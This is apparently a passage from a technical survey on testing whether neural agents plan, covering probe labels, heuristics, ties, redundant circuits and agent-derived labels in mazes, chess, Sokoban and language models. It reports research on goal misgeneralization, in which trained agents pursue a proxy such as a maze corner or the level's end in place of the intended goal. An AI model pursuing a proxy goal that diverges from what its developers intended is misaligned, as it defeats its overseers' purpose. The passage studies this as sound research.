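1. The evidence for planning is that the agent chose the solver's action in all the tested states.
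2. Some heuristic would have chosen the same action in all of those states.
3. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first.

It follows that the agreement does not favour planning over the heuristic. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(actions | planning) / P(actions | heuristic).

If both explanations predict the same actions, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such states we add.

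The third premise is a basic rule of probability, so a researcher who wants to avoid the conclusion has to address the other two. They can add evidence from inside the network, although several circuits can also fit the same measurements, or test disagreement states, where the heuristic and the solver choose differently. A researcher may also start with unequal odds. If the only heuristic that fits would need a separate rule for each of a million positions, planning may have been the more likely explanation before any agreement with the solver was observed. But that is a judgement about what training tends to produce, and the agreement is not further evidence for it.

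*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem for rewards. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but can lead to different behaviour in new ones. These differ from pairs such as a reward and its double, which no behaviour can distinguish.

### An example with 1,000 mazes

Suppose a researcher takes one state from each of 1,000 mazes, and every state has a single optimal action. The heuristic "step towards the goal" picks that action in 900 of the states. In the other 100, a wall blocks the direct way, so the shortest path starts in a different direction.

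A probe that reads only the heuristic's action scores 90% on the solver's labels. So does a probe that reads the solver's action but makes random errors in a tenth of states:

| What the probe reads | All 1,000 states | 900 agreement states | 100 disagreement states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heuristic's action, without errors | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| The solver's action, with 10% random errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |

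The agent may still have a plan even though the probe's result is 0%. If the probe can fit nine tenths of the training states by finding the goal's direction, it may learn only that and miss a plan stored in the same activations. Training the probe on equal numbers of agreement and disagreement states removes most of the advantage of learning only the goal's direction.

The researcher can also look at the agent's own moves. Suppose that in disagreement states, an agent that plans but sometimes slips would make the solver's move 80% of the time and the heuristic's move 20% of the time, while an agent that follows the heuristic would do the reverse. Each solver move multiplies the odds of planning by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each heuristic move divides them by 4. If the researcher goes with the majority, seven disagreement states keep the chance of a wrong verdict down to 3.3%. The number depends heavily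 on how reliably each kind of agent behaves:

| How often each agent makes the solver's move (planner / heuristic) | States needed for under 5% error | States needed for under 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 3 | 5 |
| 80% / 20% | 7 | 13 |
| 60% / 40% | about 70 | about 135 |

One state in ten is a disagreement state here, so finding 13 of them at random requires sampling about 130 states. The states also have to be independent, since twenty cells behind the same wall are closer to one test than to twenty.

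The calculation assumes that the agent either always plans or always follows the heuristic. If it sometimes plans and sometimes follows the heuristic, the researcher needs to estimate the proportion, and about 100 disagreement states are enough to do so to within 10 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the agent departs from the solver in fewer than 10% of disagreement states, the researcher needs to see it choose the solver's move in 29 of them in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

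Even 29 out of 29 would be evidence only against the rule "step towards the goal". An agent that keeps a wall on its left also gets around obstacles, and its first step will sometimes match the shortest path. The researcher therefore also needs states where the wall-following rule fails.

### Mazes with the goal in one region

Training can unintentionally make two explanations of an agent's behavior agree almost perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In mazes like those it trained on, a solver's path to the cheese would have been an excellent label for this agent, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the agent was looking for cheese.

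The agent still found its way around walls to the corner, so its behaviour is not evidence that it cannot plan. The false positive here is about the goal, because "go to the corner" gave the same routes as "go to the cheese". When the cheese could appear anywhere in a larger region during training, the agent became better at finding it elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

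The same failure occurred in CoinRun, a video game where the agent runs past obstacles to a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right of the level usually ran to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this. Those levels were disagreement states, so training on them favoured going to the coin over running to the end of the level.

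The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than following the rule "go right". When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which favours "go right". But the agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so a probe trained on values would have indicated a different goal from the one its moves indicated.

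Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent from the same project whose cheese had appeared anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares during training. They kept the 5,239 of 10,000 runs in which the cheese was outside that region and the maze had a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. These mazes have no loops, so ties cannot affect the result.

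The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these cases, so it would be wrong to say either that it ignores the cheese or that it always wants it. A statistical model given three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A shortest path doesn't depend on straight-line distance, so this suggests that the agent is attracted to cheese it sees nearby.

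Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the network, each a 16×16 grid of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. Replacing them with activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. A probe for the cheese's location would therefore succeed, and patching would confirm that the agent uses this information, even though the agent often goes to the corner.

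*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) turns this accident into an adjustable test. It rebuilds the task with a setting α, the probability that the cheese is placed at random instead of in the top-left corner. When α is zero, training cannot distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Raising α adds levels in which the two goals conflict.

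### Collections of local rules

A network can use hundreds of narrow rules rather than a single heuristic. Each rule is right in some states, and together they can give the correct answer almost everywhere.

The best-known case is arithmetic, where a calculator takes the place of the solver. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They used activation patching to find the neurons that mattered. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

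Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Together, rules like this can narrow down the answer even though none of them subtracts. "Between 150 and 180" leaves 31 whole numbers, "even" leaves 16 of those, and "3 more than a multiple of 5" leaves 158, 168 and 178. One more range rule could pick out 158.

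The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to a pattern of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Wrong answers had slightly more matching neurons than right ones, so the model's mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. In total, though, those neurons gave the correct number less support when the model answered wrongly.

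Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and contrasted it with an algorithm. Later work has made the contrast less sharp. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small exploratory analysis, that such neurons may be parts of circuits that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months by first adding in base 10 and then converting the sum to the right cycle. It traced the addition to 28 neurons that the model uses for several kinds of question.

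Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that models use a shared core of heuristic neurons for arithmetic problems written as symbols, code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run usually fixed the error, and did so in over 97% of cases for addition and subtraction. The copied activations may already have contained the answer, however, so the repair shows that the formats share neurons but reveals little about how those neurons calculate.

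A neuron that looks like a heuristic on its own can therefore be part of a more orderly procedure. For comparison, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that adds numbers modulo 113 by combining rotations around a circle. To add 55 and 71, it rotates 126 steps around a circle of 113 steps, ending at 13. The same method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

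States where the simple rule and the optimal method disagree give clearer evidence of which one an agent uses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. A simpler one is to weigh two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

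They fitted formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity. For metric lengths in one of the models, a formula based on the true difference in size (on a logarithmic scale) explained 69.0% of the variation, and one that used only the direction of the two cues explained 81.7%. In close comparisons, where the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller and the cues often conflicted, the true difference explained 2.2% and the cues 76.3%. The 2.2% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model ignores the true difference, because that difference hardly varies among such close pairs. The 76.3% is the stronger result, because the two crude cues still predict the model's preferences where they are a poor guide to the right answer.

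In board games, the simple rules a network learns may predict which moves are legal rather than which are good. Nikankin and colleagues mention a network that learned to predict legal moves through many heuristics. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tests a similar explanation for Othello, where a move captures a line of enemy pieces. In this explanation, each rule checks for a certain number of pieces to flip in one direction before a particular square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board from their internal features with up to 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the models represent the board, but a large set of local rules could produce the same representation as replaying the game move by move.

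Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to find the best move in noughts and crosses, using labels from an exhaustive search. The trained models were right in 27% to 76% of cases. Untrained models scored at most 8%, even when forced to use the same answer format, so learning the format does not explain the improvement.

Their results show why a solver score should be compared with chance. In positions with one or two legal moves, their best model chose an optimal move 83.1% of the time, but a random legal move would have been optimal 76.0% of the time. With five or more legal moves, the figures were 63.6% and 39.2%. The model achieved 29.7% of the possible improvement over chance, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), in the first case and 40.2% in the second, so it was more skilled in the positions where its raw score was lower.

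Nagar and Tan argue that the models rely on facts stated in the prompt, such as whose turn it is, and not on strategy. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was presented as a grid of characters instead of sentences, which supports the view that the models depend on wording. Nagar and Tan also found that the models chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected copies of a board only about 57% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the high chance levels imply that many positions have several best moves, and a perfect planner that broke ties by square number would also fail this test.

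### Search in the text, shallow choices

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in a game this text can look much like search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models' moves depend on this apparent search.

The game was four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, with pieces allowed on any empty square. Fourteen models provided their full reasoning, in 9,696 texts from 1,092 games. Another language model turned each text into a tree of candidate moves, expected replies and so on. On 140 texts that a person had also converted, the two sets of trees had an average similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical.

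The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a move from the same tree. Both score a board by features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. The shallow method scores the board immediately after each candidate move. The full-tree method scores the boards at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each player makes the best choice.

Suppose move A leads to a board worth 5, but the text also includes a reply that reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a board worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. The shallow method picks A and the full-tree method picks B, so this turn is a disagreement state. Across disagreement states, the shallow method alone predicted the model's actual move 1,236 times, and the full-tree method alone did so 512 times. The shallow method also gave the better overall fit for all 13 models with enough data.

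This could have been an artefact of the fitting, so the researchers generated artificial moves from each method and checked whether the analysis identified their source. It identified both methods correctly for 12 of the 13 models. They also replaced the scoring features with a more general set. The shallow method still fitted better, but three models now gave some weight to deeper positions, between 0.21 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the full-tree method. "Mostly shallow" is therefore a safer description than "entirely shallow", and 512 turns are too many to dismiss.

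Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs that mentioned no move beyond the first, the figures dropped to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring paragraphs that mentioned later moves lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

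The models' final choices therefore depended little on the text of the deeper lines. But a restored paragraph could include a verdict such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have written after examining the replies. Deleting the replies does not undo their effect on the verdict. A stricter test would change a reply early in the text and have the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning.

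The study also covers only one game, and most of the models date from 2025. Its design is still useful for agents in general, because it compares explanations using the moves the agent made and doesn't need a solver's best move.

### What three controls rule out

Baseline probes, weaker models and counter-heuristic states each deal with a different simple explanation. A counter-heuristic state is a disagreement state that a researcher builds to make a known heuristic choose wrongly.

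| Control | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline probe | The probe worked out the label from the raw input by itself | The network computed a heuristic and the probe reads it |
| Weaker model | Rules that the weaker model has learned | Rules that only the larger network has learned |
| Counter-heuristic state | The heuristic that the state opposes | Other heuristics, or an unusual reaction to an unfamiliar state |

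In the 1,000 mazes, a baseline probe given the coordinates of the agent and the goal could score 90%, which would show the researcher that the same score on the agent's activations means little. As in the grid with tied routes, a baseline given an image may not reveal this.

A weaker model can help filter out states that simple rules solve, including rules the researcher has not thought of. Suppose a small network solves 60 of the 100 disagreement states because it has learned to turn towards the nearest gap in a wall. After those states are dropped, the larger agent could still solve some of the remaining 40 with a simple rule that the small network has not learned, such as one for two walls in a row. For the same reason, filtering chess puzzles with a weaker network cannot exclude every heuristic in Leela.

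States where the heuristic and the solver disagree give the most direct test, but they tend to look unusual. An agent that fails in a maze with one enormous wall may be following the heuristic, or it may never have seen such a wall. To tell which, the researcher can pair each maze with a copy that has a gap in the wall directly between the agent and the goal. The heuristic and the solver agree in the copy, so an agent that fails there too probably has trouble with the wall itself. An agent that succeeds only in the copy is more likely to be following the heuristic.

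### When a set of rules amounts to planning

The objection that heuristics and planning are not really distinct, because a rich enough set of heuristics is itself a form of planning, is partly right. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes heuristic planning as a search function combined with a heuristic that evaluates the positions the search reaches. So finding heuristics in a network is not evidence that it doesn't plan.

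Leela seems to contain both simple rules and lookahead. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined layer by layer, the network preferred a greedy capture in the early layers, a forcing check by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12 and finally the correct knight sacrifice. The early preferences look like rules of thumb, yet the same network also carries information back from future moves.

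A table that lists the best move for every state of a finite game would match a perfect planner in every state, so behaviour alone could never distinguish them. The table still does not plan in the sense used here, because it never works out the consequences of a move. To distinguish a large set of rules from planning, a researcher needs predictions about mistakes, unfamiliar combinations and the effects of interventions.

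An agent that plans to a limited depth should make more mistakes as the solution requires it to look further ahead, while an agent that combines cues should make more mistakes when the cues conflict, even if the right move wins immediately. A researcher can vary depth and cue conflict separately by using positions with each combination of the two. In most ordinary test sets they occur together, since the obvious move is often wrong in positions that require looking far ahead.

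An agent that can work out the result of each step should also handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as two types of wall that never appeared together in training. An agent that follows a set of separate rules should fail when none of them covers the combination. Success on larger mazes is less informative, since DT-Net solved them with something close to dead-end filling, which never compares routes.

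Interventions can most directly distinguish a planner from a set of simple rules. Suppose a researcher finds activations that represent where the agent would be after stepping RIGHT, and edits them so that the step appears to lead into a dead end. A planner should now avoid RIGHT, but rules that read only the current state should give the same move as before, because that state hasn't changed. The researcher could also remove parts of the network. Removing one rule should mainly affect the states where it applies, as in the arithmetic experiments, while removing the component that works out the next state should affect every decision that depends on looking ahead.

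## How ties and redundancy distort circuit claims

After each intervention, researchers often measure the log odds of the solver's move, so the problems with solver labels also affect the experiment.

Suppose moves A and B are tied for best, the agent gives each a probability of 0.48, and the solver happens to return A. The researcher then ablates a component, removing its contribution by, for instance, setting its output to zero, and the probability of A falls to 0.10 while that of B rises to 0.86. The log odds of A fall by 2.12, from log(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 to log(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. That is more than the average effect Jenner and colleagues found when they patched the square of Leela's third move. Yet the probability that the agent chooses an optimal move is 0.96 both before and after the ablation.

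If the solver had returned B, the same ablation would have raised the log odds of the solver's move by 1.90. The component would therefore look essential to good play under one tie-breaking rule and harmful under the other.

The component may only break ties between equally good moves. Or it may work out the route that starts with A, while another part of the network works out the route that starts with B. In that case the component does find a good move, and the agent still has another when the component is removed. States with a unique optimum can separate these explanations. When A's route is the only good one, removing the component should matter little if it only breaks ties, but should do real damage if it finds that route.

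### Three ways to measure an effect

Instead of the log odds of one move, a researcher can measure the total probability of the optimal action set,

P_O(s) = Σ π(a|s), summed over the actions in O(s),

or the expected loss of value,

L(s) = Σ π(a|s) Δ(s, a), summed over all actions,

where Δ(s, a) is the gap between action a and the best action.

To compare the three, suppose the agent has two other moves. C is a detour that loses 2 points, and D drops the agent into a pit, which loses 50. The table shows three possible ablations.

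| | A | B | C | D | Change in log odds of A | P_O | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | – | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Ablation that shifts the tie | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −2.12 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Ablation that causes detours | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −2.12 | 0.20 | 2.08 |
| Ablation that causes falls | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 2.56 |

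The log odds of A are the same for the harmless shift and for the ablation that sends the agent on detours, and they barely reflect the falls. P_O does reflect the detours, but it scores a detour and a fall as equally bad. Only the expected loss is highest for the falls.

Expected loss is also the hardest to compute. It requires exact values under the agent's own objective, which are rarely available in chess, and it assumes perfect play after the current move. A rare but very large loss can also dominate the average. P_O requires only the set of optimal actions, and researchers can convert it to log odds to make it more sensitive near certainty. The drop from 0.96 to 0.92 is a drop of 0.74 in log odds.

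The log odds of a single move are still the right measure for a claim about that move, such as "this component makes the agent go left", but not for a claim that the component finds good moves, unless the optimum is unique.

Language models have a similar problem, because a model can give the same answer as "true", "True" or "TRUE". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) averages the model's raw scores over the accepted spellings. Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the tied example, A's raw score falls by 1.57 relative to the two bad moves, and the average for A and B falls by 0.49, even though their total probability hasn't changed.

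### When another component takes over

Redundancy can cause the opposite error by making an important component look unimportant. None of the three measures prevents this, because the agent's behaviour really does stay much the same after the ablation.

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 in raw score, from an original margin of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those heads together with the main three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

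*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour for whole attention layers, where removing one layer increases the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains the difficulty with an OR gate, which is on when either input is on. Suppose two components of a chess network each detect when a move loses the queen, and either one is enough to prevent the move. Ablating either one alone has no effect, so a researcher may leave both out of the circuit. A search that removes unnecessary parts may instead keep one and drop the other. That circuit gives the right answers, but it wrongly implies that the network depends on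 the component that was kept.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

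Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. Instead of deleting a neuron's signal, they varied it gradually and measured the contribution of other units to the model's true-or-false verdict. They found that the contribution of a unit r roughly follows a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it carries the opposite signal. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 at λ = 0. It seems to come to the rescue, but it was responding to the neuron all along, and before the ablation it was pushing against the correct answer.

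Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The main evidence comes from one kind of question, and the line holds only within the neuron's normal range. Still, these results are a reason to be careful with the word "backup", which implies that a component's function is to take over when another fails. On either account, a single ablation can understate how much the intact network relies on the component.

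Not every circuit has a strong substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy, repeated the search in four models, and found no compact replacement. The search could have missed a more widely distributed backup.

### Two candidate lines in chess

From about four million Lichess puzzles, Cruz selected 609 in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. One move begins line A, the puzzle's solution, and the other begins line B, the alternative. In both lines, Leela also gave at least 70% to each of the next two moves.

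Cruz describes the two moves as about equally good, but they were selected based on Leela's probabilities. A Lichess puzzle has only one winning first move, so line B normally gives up the win. The two moves are nearly tied in Leela's preferences, but they are not both optimal, and a solver label would contain only line A.

For the patching, Cruz used altered boards on which both first moves were legal but less attractive. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect, again in both directions. A researcher who knew only the solver's line would see that disrupting certain squares improved Leela's play but would have no obvious explanation for it.

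Some of this effect arises because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.45 and patching lowers only B's raw score, by 1. A's probability rises to 0.63 and its log odds rise by 0.73, although A's raw score is unchanged. The result for B's third move is therefore evidence that B's continuation affects the score Leela gives B, but it does not show that Leela compares the two lines. The ratio of A's probability to a third move's would help check this, because it stays the same if only B's score has changed.

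Cruz also examined L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When both lines had the pattern of squares this head responds to, it carried information within each line but little between them. In a few handmade positions with two forced mates, however, information crossed from one line to the other.

The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one main line. Cruz attributes this partly to Leela's probability being split between two lines, and notes that the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities in half to two thirds of the puzzles. The strict filter also left only 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups shown. Cruz acknowledges that patching can miss effects spread over many components, and that the experiments cannot show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

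### Two competing routes in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues looked more closely at how a network settles a tie. In their study of path channels, they traced competing routes through the weights of a Sokoban network that earlier work had examined with probes.

The network has 96 channels, each with one activation for every cell of the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels, which store future movements. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that cell to the right. The researchers could therefore read the plan directly from the channels.

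Small sets of weights, applied at every cell, extend routes from the boxes and targets. At a wall the activation turns negative, and the same weights carry the negative value back and erase the route. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the channel for each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a slight advantage grows until only one route is left. Separate long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can keep a plan for a later push through the same cell.

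In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared during the agent's first step, and the network settled on one during the second because the weights by which a channel strengthens itself are larger for down than for right. If a solver always chooses RIGHT in a tie, an experiment that tracks only the solver's move could mistake the connections between the two channels, which settle this tie, for connections that harm planning.

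To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the values these channels had stored from the previous step but let the channels recompute their values from the current board. This reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Solve rate is a good measure here because it doesn't depend on which of two tied routes the agent takes.

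The network has 20 channels for box pushes in only four directions, so removing one channel might have little effect. However, some channels represent pushes in the next ten steps or so and others represent later ones, and copies in several layers let a route grow by several cells before each move.

If the network chooses whichever route connects first, giving a long route a head start should make the agent take it, which a shortest-path solver would not do. The researchers started the network with two partly completed routes for a box, one 13 cells long and the other 7, each with two cells missing. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three cells missing and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter.

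Another prediction concerned large boards, where the activations faded before a route was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25 cells, whereas the original network failed on any larger than 15×15. To test whether negative activations erase blocked routes, the researchers made those activations positive. This preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

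Four networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of competition. But the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one cell sometimes changes its choice of plan for no apparent reason.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

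A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may be one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

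The researchers ran each possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. In this stricter test, swapping a neuron's activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's output. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

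As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. This makes sense because a function with two binary inputs has only four cases to get right, so many different explanations can fit it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the search still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

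Behaviour alone can't identify an agent's algorithm, and these results show that some standard tests of a network's internals can't either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may be acceptable if an explanation is meant to predict or control the network. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one answer, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

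*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later found something similar in a language model. The researchers searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlap as little as possible and found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name in every "Mary and John" sentence when run alone. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. The researchers argue that this differs from backup, because each circuit works without the other having to fail first. But they tested each one with every other connection set to zero, a state the model never normally enters. The test shows that either circuit can do the task, but not that the intact model uses both.

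Different circuits may also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each also worked on the words used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of detecting a difference, since they found one in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

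However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test whether two circuits do the same thing, because they can't infer it from how much the circuits overlap.

Redundancy may also be more common near a tie. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each two-step question in a set. One question led from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question about the main character often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Two separate subsets could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's raw score originally led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where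 the lead was larger.

Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. If it holds for agents, tied states are a poor place to look for the circuit behind a move, since many unrelated components could change which move the agent picks.

### What a circuit claim should predict

The earlier claim was that two components of a maze agent compare the lengths of two corridors and pass the shorter one on. If ablating them makes the solver's move less likely, that is weak support for the claim. The claim also implies what should happen when a researcher edits the lengths. If the left corridor has 6 cells and the right has 8, changing the stored value for the left to 9 should send the agent right. Adding 3 to both original values should not change its choice.

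The result can depend on the kind of intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Similarly, if a component stores corridor length, replacing its activations with those from a maze with a much longer corridor should change the agent's choice.

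If the agent still takes the shorter corridor without the components in the claim, something else can make the comparison, and the researcher should look for it by measuring which other components now matter more. A complete account should also include which corridor the agent takes when they are equally long, even though the choice doesn't affect its reward.

Choosing between rival circuit explanations requires an experiment for which they predict different results. Components that seem to estimate corridor length may instead count turns, if longer corridors had more turns in the test mazes. Having the agent choose between a short corridor with many turns and a long straight one would distinguish the two explanations, as would its mistakes. An agent that estimates length should make mistakes most often when the corridors differ by a single cell, while one that counts turns should make the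 same choice however long the straight corridor becomes.

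## Labels taken from the agent's own choices and beliefs

Suppose a maze agent reaches a junction where the shortest route starts LEFT. The agent goes RIGHT, turns back after two steps and then takes the left-hand route. Its value output is highest for the cell above the junction. A probe for the maze's layout does not detect the wall that blocks the right-hand route. Without that wall, the shortest route would start RIGHT. A researcher could label this state LEFT, RIGHT or UP, depending on where the label comes from.

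| Source of the label | Question it answers | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Do the activations contain the best move? | The agent may not compute or use that move |
| Next action | Has the agent settled on a move yet? | Near the output, any probe can read it |
| Later behaviour | Which route will the agent carry out? | It misses abandoned plans, and the maze may force the route |
| Agent's value estimates | Which states or actions does the agent rate highly? | The ratings may not control its moves |
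| Best action given decoded beliefs | Does the move make sense on the agent's own map? | The probe's errors look like the agent's errors |

### The next action and later behaviour

The next action is the easiest agent label to collect. It is also trivial to read near the output, because the network's last step already converts activations into move probabilities, which makes it a perfect probe for the most likely move. A probe's high score there is not evidence of a plan. Measuring how early the move becomes readable is more informative.

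Okcu and colleagues measured this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose a direction. The probability of the action it eventually took averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. In the median decision, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through, so a probe applied after that point reads a choice the model has already made.

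Agent labels can also be harder to predict than solver labels for reasons unrelated to planning. In a four-room maze, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the same activations twice, once to predict the agent's actions (45.4% accuracy) and once to predict A*'s moves (96.0%). Their method averages the activations over all visits to a state, but the agent chooses its moves partly at random. If it goes RIGHT on 60% of its visits to a cell, no prediction from the average can be right on more than 60% of them. A* can give the same answer on every visit, and in a fixed maze that answer follows from the agent's position. The difference in accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent knows the best move and ignores it.

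Labels from later behaviour, such as the box pushes in the Sokoban studies, are less trivial because the output doesn't state the whole route. However, a long corridor forces the next ten moves, so a probe could predict them from the first move and the map. The label also records only one run, and an agent that samples its moves may take a different route next time, so labelling a state from several runs is better.

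### Value estimates

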